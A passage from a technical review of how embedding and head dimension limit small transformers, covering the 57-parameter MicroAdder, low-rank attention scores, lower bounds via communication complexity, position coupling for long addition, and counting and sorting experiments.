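A trained model has to find its weights by gradient descent, although the designer can still fix the position vectors. Zarechnev and Claude (2026), in *MicroAdder*, describe a trained adder with 57 parameters, one layer and one head. It has five coordinates per token, two for the digit and three for its position:

$$p_i = \left(3.5\cos\frac{2\pi i}{10},\; 3.5\sin\frac{2\pi i}{10},\; 0.15\,i\right)$$

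The ten positions go once around a circle while the third coordinate slowly rises. Without this rise, position 0 would come right after position 9, so a head attending one place ahead from the last digits would attend to the units again. The learned normalisation weights enlarge the third coordinate more than four times relative to the first two, so the rise has a larger effect than it appears to from the formula.

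The two inputs and the sum share these vectors, so all three units digits have $p_0$, all three tens digits have $p_1$, and so on. The head therefore doesn't have to account for one number being 11 places further back than the other. Since it writes digit $i$ at the token that holds digit $i-1$ of the sum, it only has to attend one step ahead on the curve. A theorem in the next section shows that this kind of sharing is enough for adding much longer numbers. The two input digits at position $i$ get equal scores, and the sum has no digit there yet, so the head averages the two. The average doesn't preserve which number each digit came from, but this makes no difference to the sum.

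The ten digits lie on an arc of about 69 degrees. When the head averages two of them, the result points in a direction that depends only on their sum, as in the Pizza method for modular addition. The arc is short enough that averaging never shortens the vector by more than 18%, so no pair averages to zero. The curve also helps the model choose an output digit by dot product, because every point on the arc is a corner of the convex hull and can therefore have the highest dot product. A straight line would make adding even easier, but only the digits at its two ends could have the highest dot product.

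### Why the score can't be symmetric

MicroAdder uses the same projection for queries and keys and rotates the queries by a learned angle of 28 degrees. This takes one parameter instead of the 12 that a second projection would need. Without the rotation, the attention score from position 3 to position 4 would be the same as the score from position 4 to position 3.

Such symmetric scores make it hard for the head to attend to the next position from every position. At position 3, it has to score 4 higher than 2, so the score between 3 and 4 must be higher than the score between 2 and 3. At position 4, it has to score 5 higher than 3, so the score between 4 and 5 must be higher still. This is impossible on a closed circle, because the scores would have to keep rising all the way around and then rise again at the first pair. The curve isn't closed, because its third coordinate rises, so a symmetric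 solution isn't ruled out, but the scores between neighbors would have to keep rising across all ten positions.

The causal mask lets a previous-token head work with a symmetric matrix, but it doesn't help MicroAdder line up digits. Both inputs are complete before MicroAdder starts generating the sum, so the mask hides none of their digits.

The learned angle of 28 degrees doesn't by itself determine where the head attends, because the projection can stretch the circle. Neighbouring positions are 36 degrees apart on the circle, so if the projection preserved angles, the query would point about three quarters of the way to the next position. That position would score highest and the current one second, so the head could also pick up some information about the previous pair.

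Zarechnev and Claude give two different accounts of how the model handles carries. They first argue that it has to compute carries from the input digits because it can't use its earlier outputs. But when the sum starts with the units, the model has already written all the lower digits, and N8python's adder reads each carry from the most recent digit. They later write that when they made the model reuse more weights, it learned a different mechanism that passes carries through the outputs. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, which describes the version before that change, says that attention splits about evenly between the two input digits and that two MLP neurons detect whether the digits sum to at least 10. None of these accounts includes an experiment that changes the attention or the carry and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

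### Simplifications that worked only in the narrower model

MicroAdder began as a 242-parameter model with six coordinates per token. Some simplifications that failed at six dimensions worked once the researchers had reduced the model to five:

| Simplification | Six dimensions, 170 parameters | Five dimensions, 57 to 74 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same normalisation weights throughout the model | Failed, 61.5% | Worked |
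| Attention output restricted to one direction | Failed, 0.08% | Worked |
| Same matrix for attention values and final output | Failed, 94% error | Worked |
| No constant offsets in the MLP | Training didn't converge | Worked |

Zarechnev and Claude conclude that designers have to retest every simplification at each new size. However, the table doesn't show that the lower dimension made the simplifications work, because in the same step the researchers also replaced two heads with one, reduced the vocabulary from 14 tokens to 10 and replaced the table of digit vectors with a formula. Each head in the six-dimensional model had only three coordinates, while the single head in the narrower model had five. The researchers consider this the most important architectural change.

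They also improved the training. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so they made 80% of the early examples rich in carries and gradually reduced this share. A 74-parameter version trained this way learned to add from all three random starting points they tried, whereas only about one in ten had worked for a 75-parameter version trained with the earlier method. For the 57-parameter model, evindor's code repository, *MicroAdder*, lists only one successful starting point, so we don't know how often its training succeeds.

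### How much does training cost?

In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry on AdderBoard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. AdderBoard listed MicroAdder at 67 parameters, while the project itself reports 57. Zarechnev and Claude estimated how many more parameters a learned model needs by comparing their 57 with hand-coded models of 36 to 40, which gave a ratio of 1.43 for the 40-parameter model. The ratio is 5.7 when the later 10-parameter entry is used instead. Neither ratio is a stable estimate of what gradient descent needs, because both records depend on how much effort people have put into them. The counting rules also matter, since MicroAdder has ten fixed positional numbers that AdderBoard doesn't count, and a contest that counted them could put it at 67.

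The number of dimensions per token also fell over time. Claude Code's first trained model had 16, and its notes describe a sharp transition at that width. Several teams then settled on 7, and later entries worked with 4 and then 3. Better training and more weight sharing made these reductions possible, though 16 and 7 had looked like natural limits at the time.

The smallest trained entry on the board uses three coordinates, while MicroAdder uses five because it stores position in the residual stream. Position takes up three of MicroAdder's coordinates, leaving two for everything else. The three-coordinate model uses RoPE, which takes up no coordinates in the residual stream. The hand-coded models with a period of 19 also use RoPE and have two coordinates. These models suggest that two dimensions are enough for the digits and the arithmetic if position is supplied separately.

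Most of this evidence comes from hobby projects. Twelve of the 19 trained entries on the April board credit an AI tool, and MicroAdder's write-up is "not a real scientific paper", according to its own repository. Claims about accuracy are still fairly reliable, because anyone can run the published models on the same test. MicroAdder got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen to be difficult. Claims about what can't be trained are much weaker, because the successful models came from long searches over designs and starting points, and one failed run may only mean the training method was poor.

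Some evidence from outside the contest supports the idea that trained adders attend to matching digits. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* finds that the attention of a model adding five-digit numbers moves through the digit pairs in order. But the designers of the smallest adders build in part of this alignment. In N8python's prompt, removing one of the zeros between the two numbers would move every digit of the first number one place closer to the answer, and the heads that look 22 and 23 places back would attend to the wrong digits.

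## What does embedding dimension limit in a small transformer?

The smallest adders have only two or three coordinates per token, but one needs 64-bit arithmetic and others depend on a layout that keeps matching digits a fixed distance apart. "Capacity" can thus refer to several resources. Embedding dimension limits how much the residual stream can hold at each token, and head dimension limits how finely one head can compare two tokens. MLP width limits how many separate conditions a layer can test, and numerical precision limits how close two values can be while remaining distinct. A model can often make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another.

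### The rank of the scores

The attention scores of $n$ tokens form a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Its rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others follow by scaling and adding. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers*, prove that adding position vectors at the input limits this rank. If the rows of $E$ and $P$ are the token and position vectors, the table is

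$$S = \big[(E+P)W_Q^\top\big]\,\big[(E+P)W_K^\top\big]^\top$$

Each factor has $d_h$ columns, where $d_h$ is the head dimension, so the rank is at most $d_h$ regardless of the residual stream's width. The purely positional part of the scores also has rank at most $d_h$.

Their remedy, DIET, keeps position out of the stream and adds a separate table of positional scores in each head:

$$S = E\,W_Q^\top W_K\,E^\top + P_Q P_K^\top$$

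$P_Q$ and $P_K$ have $d_p$ columns each, so the rank can reach $d_h + d_p$. A BERT-sized model with DIET averaged 85.3 on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.8 for ordinary BERT. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the average was 58.9 with DIET and 55.3 without it. DIET did not make training take longer.

The score tables in DIET's first layer had a higher rank, but this doesn't show that rank caused the improvement, because DIET also gives each head its own position parameters and moves the vectors that mark which of two text segments a token belongs to. In a version with relative positions, moving the segment vectors alone raised the averages by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

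The head dimension isn't always the tightest limit on the rank of the positional scores. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, but the model's position vectors lie mostly in three dimensions, so the positional scores in its first layer have a rank of about three, apart from small corrections.

### Sharp patterns from low-rank scores

The bound applies to the scores, but the head's output depends on the weights after the softmax. Suppose four positions lie on a circle and a head looks one place back. Its scores before masking are on the left, and its weights with a causal mask and a very large β are on the right:

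$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-1&0&1\\ 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&-1\\ -1&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last two rows of $S$ are the first two with their signs reversed, so $S$ has rank 2. $A$ has rank 3. With $n$ positions, the scores still have rank 2, while the previous-token pattern has rank $n-1$.

The exponential in the softmax creates the extra rank. Squaring a cosine gives a wave of twice the frequency, higher powers give higher frequencies, and the exponential contains every power:

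$$e^{\beta\cos\theta} = I_0(\beta) + 2\sum_{m\ge 1} I_m(\beta)\cos m\theta$$

The coefficients $I_m$ are the modified Bessel functions. At β = 1, the coefficient of the fourth frequency is 0.2% of $I_0$, so a few waves describe the pattern almost completely. At β = 10, that coefficient is 44% of $I_0$.

A causal mask makes the exact rank of a pattern even less informative. The mask makes the matrix of attention weights triangular, and the softmax gives every token some weight on itself, so the diagonal has no zeros and the rank is always $n$. Even a head whose scores are all zero, which only computes a running average, has rank $n$. The rank of the previous-token pattern drops to $n-1$ only in the limit where every token after the first puts no weight on itself.

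The bound on the scores does matter for soft patterns with irregular weights. Taking logarithms of the weights recovers the scores up to one constant per row, so, apart from those constants, the logarithms must form a table of rank at most $d_h$. A steady exponential decline needs only one dimension because its logarithms form a straight line. But if every pair among 512 tokens needs its own particular weight, a 64-dimensional head can't produce them all, because a rank-64 table of that size has 262,144 entries but only 61,440 independent parameters.

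An irregular attention pattern can be represented in few dimensions if each token has a single target. The keys can lie on a circle, and each query can point at its target's key, so the scores have rank 2 whichever targets we choose. The residual stream then needs four coordinates for position, two for the token's own place and two for its target's. Irregular patterns with several targets per token are more demanding.

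### Averaging over chosen positions

Sanford and colleagues studied this in the task where each token lists $q$ positions and the head averages the data stored there. Their construction, described earlier, uses a head dimension that grows roughly in proportion to $q$. They also prove that no one-layer, one-head model can do much better, because such a model fails whenever $mp$ is below a constant times $q$, where $m$ is the head dimension and $p$ is the number of bits per coordinate. In their theorems, "embedding dimension" means the width of the queries and keys, which is the head dimension here.

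The proof turns the head into a communication channel between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a list drawn from the same $q$ items, and they want to know whether the lists share an item. Every item has two positions in the text. One always holds −1, and Bob sets the other to 1 if the item is on his list and to −1 if it isn't. Alice controls a token that specifies $q$ positions, one for each item. She picks the position Bob set if the item is on her list, and the position that always holds −1 if it isn't. The average of the values at these $q$ positions is −1 only if the two lists have no items in common.

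To compute the average, Bob needs only Alice's query, which contains $mp$ bits. But any reliable method of comparing two such lists needs about $q$ bits in the worst case, so $mp$ must be at least about $q$. A query with 64 coordinates of 16 bits contains 1,024 bits, which is too few for lists of many thousands of positions. This limit holds no matter what the MLPs compute, so making them wider doesn't remove it.

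Plain fully connected networks must be much wider for the same kind of task. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024), they make errors even on average inputs unless their first layer has at least one neuron for every coordinate of every token.

The head dimension needed also depends on how many tokens have to interact. A head dimension of three is enough to check whether the number at a token and some other number in the text add up to a multiple of $M$. If the sum has to include two other numbers, one layer can do it only if the product of heads, head dimension and precision grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. When those two numbers are neighbours, two layers with three dimensions are enough, since the first layer can add each neighbouring pair.

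A second layer also helps with the induction heads task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that with one layer, the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the precision must grow with the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed, and the precision only needs to grow as the logarithm of the length.

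*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) covers one such task, which is to look up 1 in a table that gives a value for every number, then look up the result in the same table. Even with exact real numbers, a single layer needs an embedding dimension or an output MLP that grows as a power of the text's length.

### Adding very long numbers

Addition is much easier if the model knows which digits belong together. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, give matching digits of the two inputs and the sum the same position label, as MicroAdder does. They prove that a transformer with one layer and two heads can then add numbers of up to

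$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, for any embedding dimension $d$ of at least 21. This comes to 1,022 digits with $d = 37$ and over a million with $d = 57$. The theorem assumes that the model has no normalisation layers, that zeros pad the numbers to equal length, and that the model writes the sum starting with the units.

One head collects the two digits for the current place, and the other collects the digits needed to work out the carry. Suppose the model is adding 653 + 049, has written 2 and 0, and must now write 7. The first head attends to 6 and 0. As in N8python's adder, the second attends to 5, 4 and the 0 just written, which together determine the carry.

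The exponential arises because $k$ coordinates can hold $2^k$ different labels, each a string of plus and minus ones. The dot product of a string with itself is $k$, and with any other string it is at most $k-2$, so each label scores highest with itself. The theorem's formula leaves room for two such strings per token, which would be consistent with storing the token's own label and its neighbour's. Storing the neighbour's label is useful because adding 1 to a binary number isn't linear, so no single matrix can turn every label into the next one, as a rotation does on a circle.

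These strings are a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping β small. Ten coordinates give 1,024 distinct labels, and if the strings are scaled to length 1, the target gets 99% of the weight at a β of about 35. For the same number of positions, two circles needed a β of 620, and random directions in 64 dimensions needed 13.

The theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution, but a trained model with one layer and two heads had similar attention patterns. Models with four heads trained on sums of up to 10 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on 70-digit sums, and training on up to 30 digits was enough for 200-digit sums. During training, the labels started from a random number, so every position vector received some training. The best checkpoint of each run was chosen by its loss on 200-digit sums, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

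Shared position labels matter more for addition than extra embedding dimensions. Without any positional information, a one-layer model predicts the same first digit for every rearrangement of the prompt that leaves the last token in place. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right, whatever its embedding dimension.

### Looking up a value

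The number of dimensions a model needs can also depend on how the input is arranged. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025) studies a model that receives a table of $n$ keys with their values, followed by one key, and must return that key's value. The paper compares five ways to write the table.

In four of them, one layer with one head and four dimensions is enough. If each token contains both a key and its value, two coordinates place the key on a circle and two do the same for the value. The head finds the matching key and copies the value. If keys and values are in separate tokens but the keys are in order, a value's position determines its key, so the position vector can replace the key. Without either, the head would have nothing to match. Neighbouring keys on the circle get closer together as the table grows, so the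 precision has to grow too, but only as $\log n$.

The fifth arrangement puts keys and values in alternating tokens, with the keys in any order. The token that holds a value then contains no information about its key. Strobl and colleagues prove that one layer with $h$ heads needs

$$hdp \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\,n\log_2 n$$

Alice now knows all the values, and Bob knows all the keys. Bob has to find the value that belongs to key 0. Alice doesn't know where that key is, so her message has to identify the whole list of values, which takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. For each head, she can send only a weighted sum of her tokens and their total weight, which together take at most $3dp$ bits.

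A two-layer model avoids the problem using seven dimensions. A previous-token head in the first layer can copy each key to the value that follows it, which gives the second layer the easier arrangement. A single layer can also succeed with $2n+2$ dimensions by copying the entire table into the last token and using a large MLP for the lookup.

The constructions with four and seven dimensions use hard attention, which selects one token outright. To see what training finds with softmax, the researchers trained one-layer models on tables with 100 keys, five times for each setting. The table gives the accuracy of the best run:

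| Arrangement | $d = 4$ | $d = 8$ | $d = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value in one token, keys in order | 16% | 93% | 100% |
| Key and value in one token, keys shuffled | 8% | 67% | 100% |
| Separate tokens, keys in order | 19% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Four dimensions are enough in theory, but no run with four came close. A likely reason is the small score gap between keys on a circle of 100, since softmax needs a β of about 2,700 to put 99% of its weight on the right key. Training was still unreliable with sixteen dimensions, where the five runs with shuffled keys in the same token as their values averaged only 25%.

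In the fifth arrangement, a one-layer model with 32 dimensions reached 70% accuracy on tables of 20 keys, and a two-layer model reached 100%. The lower bound doesn't explain the one-layer model's errors, because it requires only 29 bits for 20 keys, which fit in one 32-bit coordinate. Raising the dimension to 100 reduced both models' accuracy to about 5%, the level of guessing. The models had no layer normalisation, which may have made the wider models harder to train.

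### Two ways to count

In the easiest cases in *Function Evaluation*, attention does nearly all the computation. For counting, a model can rely on either attention or the MLP, and the available dimensions determine which is possible. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each token occurs in its sequence. For A B D D B B, the answer is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The models had no position vectors or causal mask because order doesn't matter for this task. Each sequence had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and the embedding dimension and number of MLP neurons each ranged from 1 to 128.

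The first method, relation-based counting, compares tokens in the attention layer. Suppose the sequence begins with a special marker, and a token attends equally to the marker and to every copy of itself, but not to other tokens. With three copies, the marker gets a quarter of the weight, and with $c$ copies it gets $1/(1+c)$, so the MLP only needs to read one direction. Behrens and colleagues prove that a single neuron is enough if the embedding dimension is at least the vocabulary size. The output layer then turns the neuron's value into a count. One trained model with two neurons and 45 dimensions reached 99.9%, and its weight on the marker tracked the count.

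Without the marker, softmax attention can't use this method. The attention weights add up to 1, so averaging leaves any component that all tokens share unchanged, however many tokens there are.

In the second method, inventory-based counting, the MLP does the comparison. The attention layer averages all tokens equally, and the MLP has one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. If the token vectors are perpendicular to each other, the vector at B in the example has a component of 1 + 3/6 = 1.5 along B's direction and 2/6 along D's. The 1 is there because the residual connection adds the token's own vector. Each neuron subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so only B's neuron is active. Its value is 0.5, and multiplying by six gives the count, 3. A model with softmax attention and no marker came close to perfect accuracy only when both the embedding dimension and the number of neurons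 were larger than the vocabulary.

Token directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, because counts are whole numbers and rounding removes small errors. If the directions of any two different tokens overlap by at most $\varepsilon$, the other nine tokens in a sequence of ten can change a count by at most $9\varepsilon$, so the rounded count is still right if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.056. With 32 different tokens, this kind of worst-case argument saves at most two dimensions, since the overlap can't be that small with fewer than 30.

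Softmax attention reduces the required dimension much further because it can suppress tokens whose embeddings only partly overlap with the current token's. Behrens and colleagues show that about $\log_2(T+1) + 2$ dimensions can be enough for a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, or roughly seven dimensions for 32 tokens. Even two dimensions can give perfect accuracy if the precision keeps growing.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for long texts and large vocabularies. If the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding dimension, the error of inventory-based counting on some inputs grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. Comparing tokens in attention still works, but the MLP must turn an attention weight of $1/c$ into the count $c$. A model without position vectors must do the same conversion when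 it computes a token's position from the causal mask.

Yehudai and colleagues state that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the text's length, $n$. This seems too strict if the model may round its answer. About $\sqrt{2n}$ straight segments can approximate the curve $1/x$ to within half a unit, and each segment takes one neuron, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 45 neurons. But the segments' slopes can reach about $n^2$, so using fewer neurons requires larger weights and greater precision.

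They also prove a limit for models of any depth with bounded weights. For texts with $N$ tokens before the final one and a vocabulary of $m$, the error on some input is at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{C}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights and embeddings and on the number of heads and layers. For a fixed $d$, a larger vocabulary shrinks the second term, and the error approaches half the length of the text. The effect is strongest in very narrow models. With 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the denominator is 99 for $d = 2$ but only about 0.15 for $d = 64$, so the bound has much less force there.

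Yehudai and colleagues report that accuracy dropped in their training experiments when the vocabulary became larger than the embedding dimension. This is consistent with the constructions that use fewer dimensions, because those need weights that training may not produce.

### Sorting with more dimensions than necessary

A model that is already accurate may still benefit from more dimensions. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to sort lists of six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. Each model had one attention head and an embedding dimension between 2 and 128. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a move that completed the sort and a small penalty for each move that did not.

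Accuracy, the share of all possible lists for which a model chose a correct swap, levelled off at a low embedding dimension. Above 16 dimensions, 99.2% of the models for lists of six numbers reached 100% accuracy, compared with 37.4% of those for lists of eight. More training raised average accuracy on the longer lists from 74% after two million steps to 91% after ten million, so dimension wasn't the only obstacle.

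In many models, the last token's attention scores put the numbers in order, with lower scores for lower numbers. These models tended to swap the two neighbours whose scores differed most. In accurate models, this rule predicted 76% to 77% of the swaps, and over 90% were among the rule's top two choices.

This internal order kept becoming more consistent as embedding dimension increased, well past the point where accuracy stopped improving. At very low dimensions, the scores ordered about half of all pairs of numbers correctly, which is chance level. The figure levelled off at around 30 dimensions, reaching 87% for lists of six and 78% for the accurate models on lists of eight.

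One coordinate is enough to store the order of any number of values. Reading the swap from the attention output takes a few more dimensions. For a linear layer to recover every difference between neighbouring weights, the output needs at least five dimensions for six numbers and seven for eight. The improvement between seven and 30 dimensions therefore probably reflects which solutions training finds, rather than which solutions are possible.

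Narrow models could also have an internal order despite the 50% figure. Some models might rank the numbers upwards and others downwards, which would average out to 50%, or a model might store the order somewhere other than the last token's scores.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that narrow models fall into a "local greedy trap" because they fix an obvious local error instead of a larger global one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the task, because swapping any two neighbours that are out of order brings the list one step closer to being sorted. A model can therefore sort the list in the fewest possible such swaps without representing the whole order.

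### Is accuracy the right measure?

For the sorting models, accuracy is a better measure of capacity than how orderly the attention scores are. The researchers tested every possible list, so a narrow model with 100% accuracy has enough dimensions for the task. More orderly attention scores make such a model easier to interpret but can't make it more accurate.

How a model represents position matters more when a test covers only some of the inputs. In the Sudoku experiment described earlier, all the models did equally well on the training puzzles, but those whose position vectors came closer to the true grid did better on new ones. Every model had the same embedding dimension, and the difference came from the initial size of the position vectors.

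The sorting study could distinguish between the two explanations by holding some lists out of training. If wider models did better on those lists than narrow models with equal training accuracy, their more consistent internal order might be helping them generalise. If narrow models did just as well, the order would mainly make the wider models easier to study.
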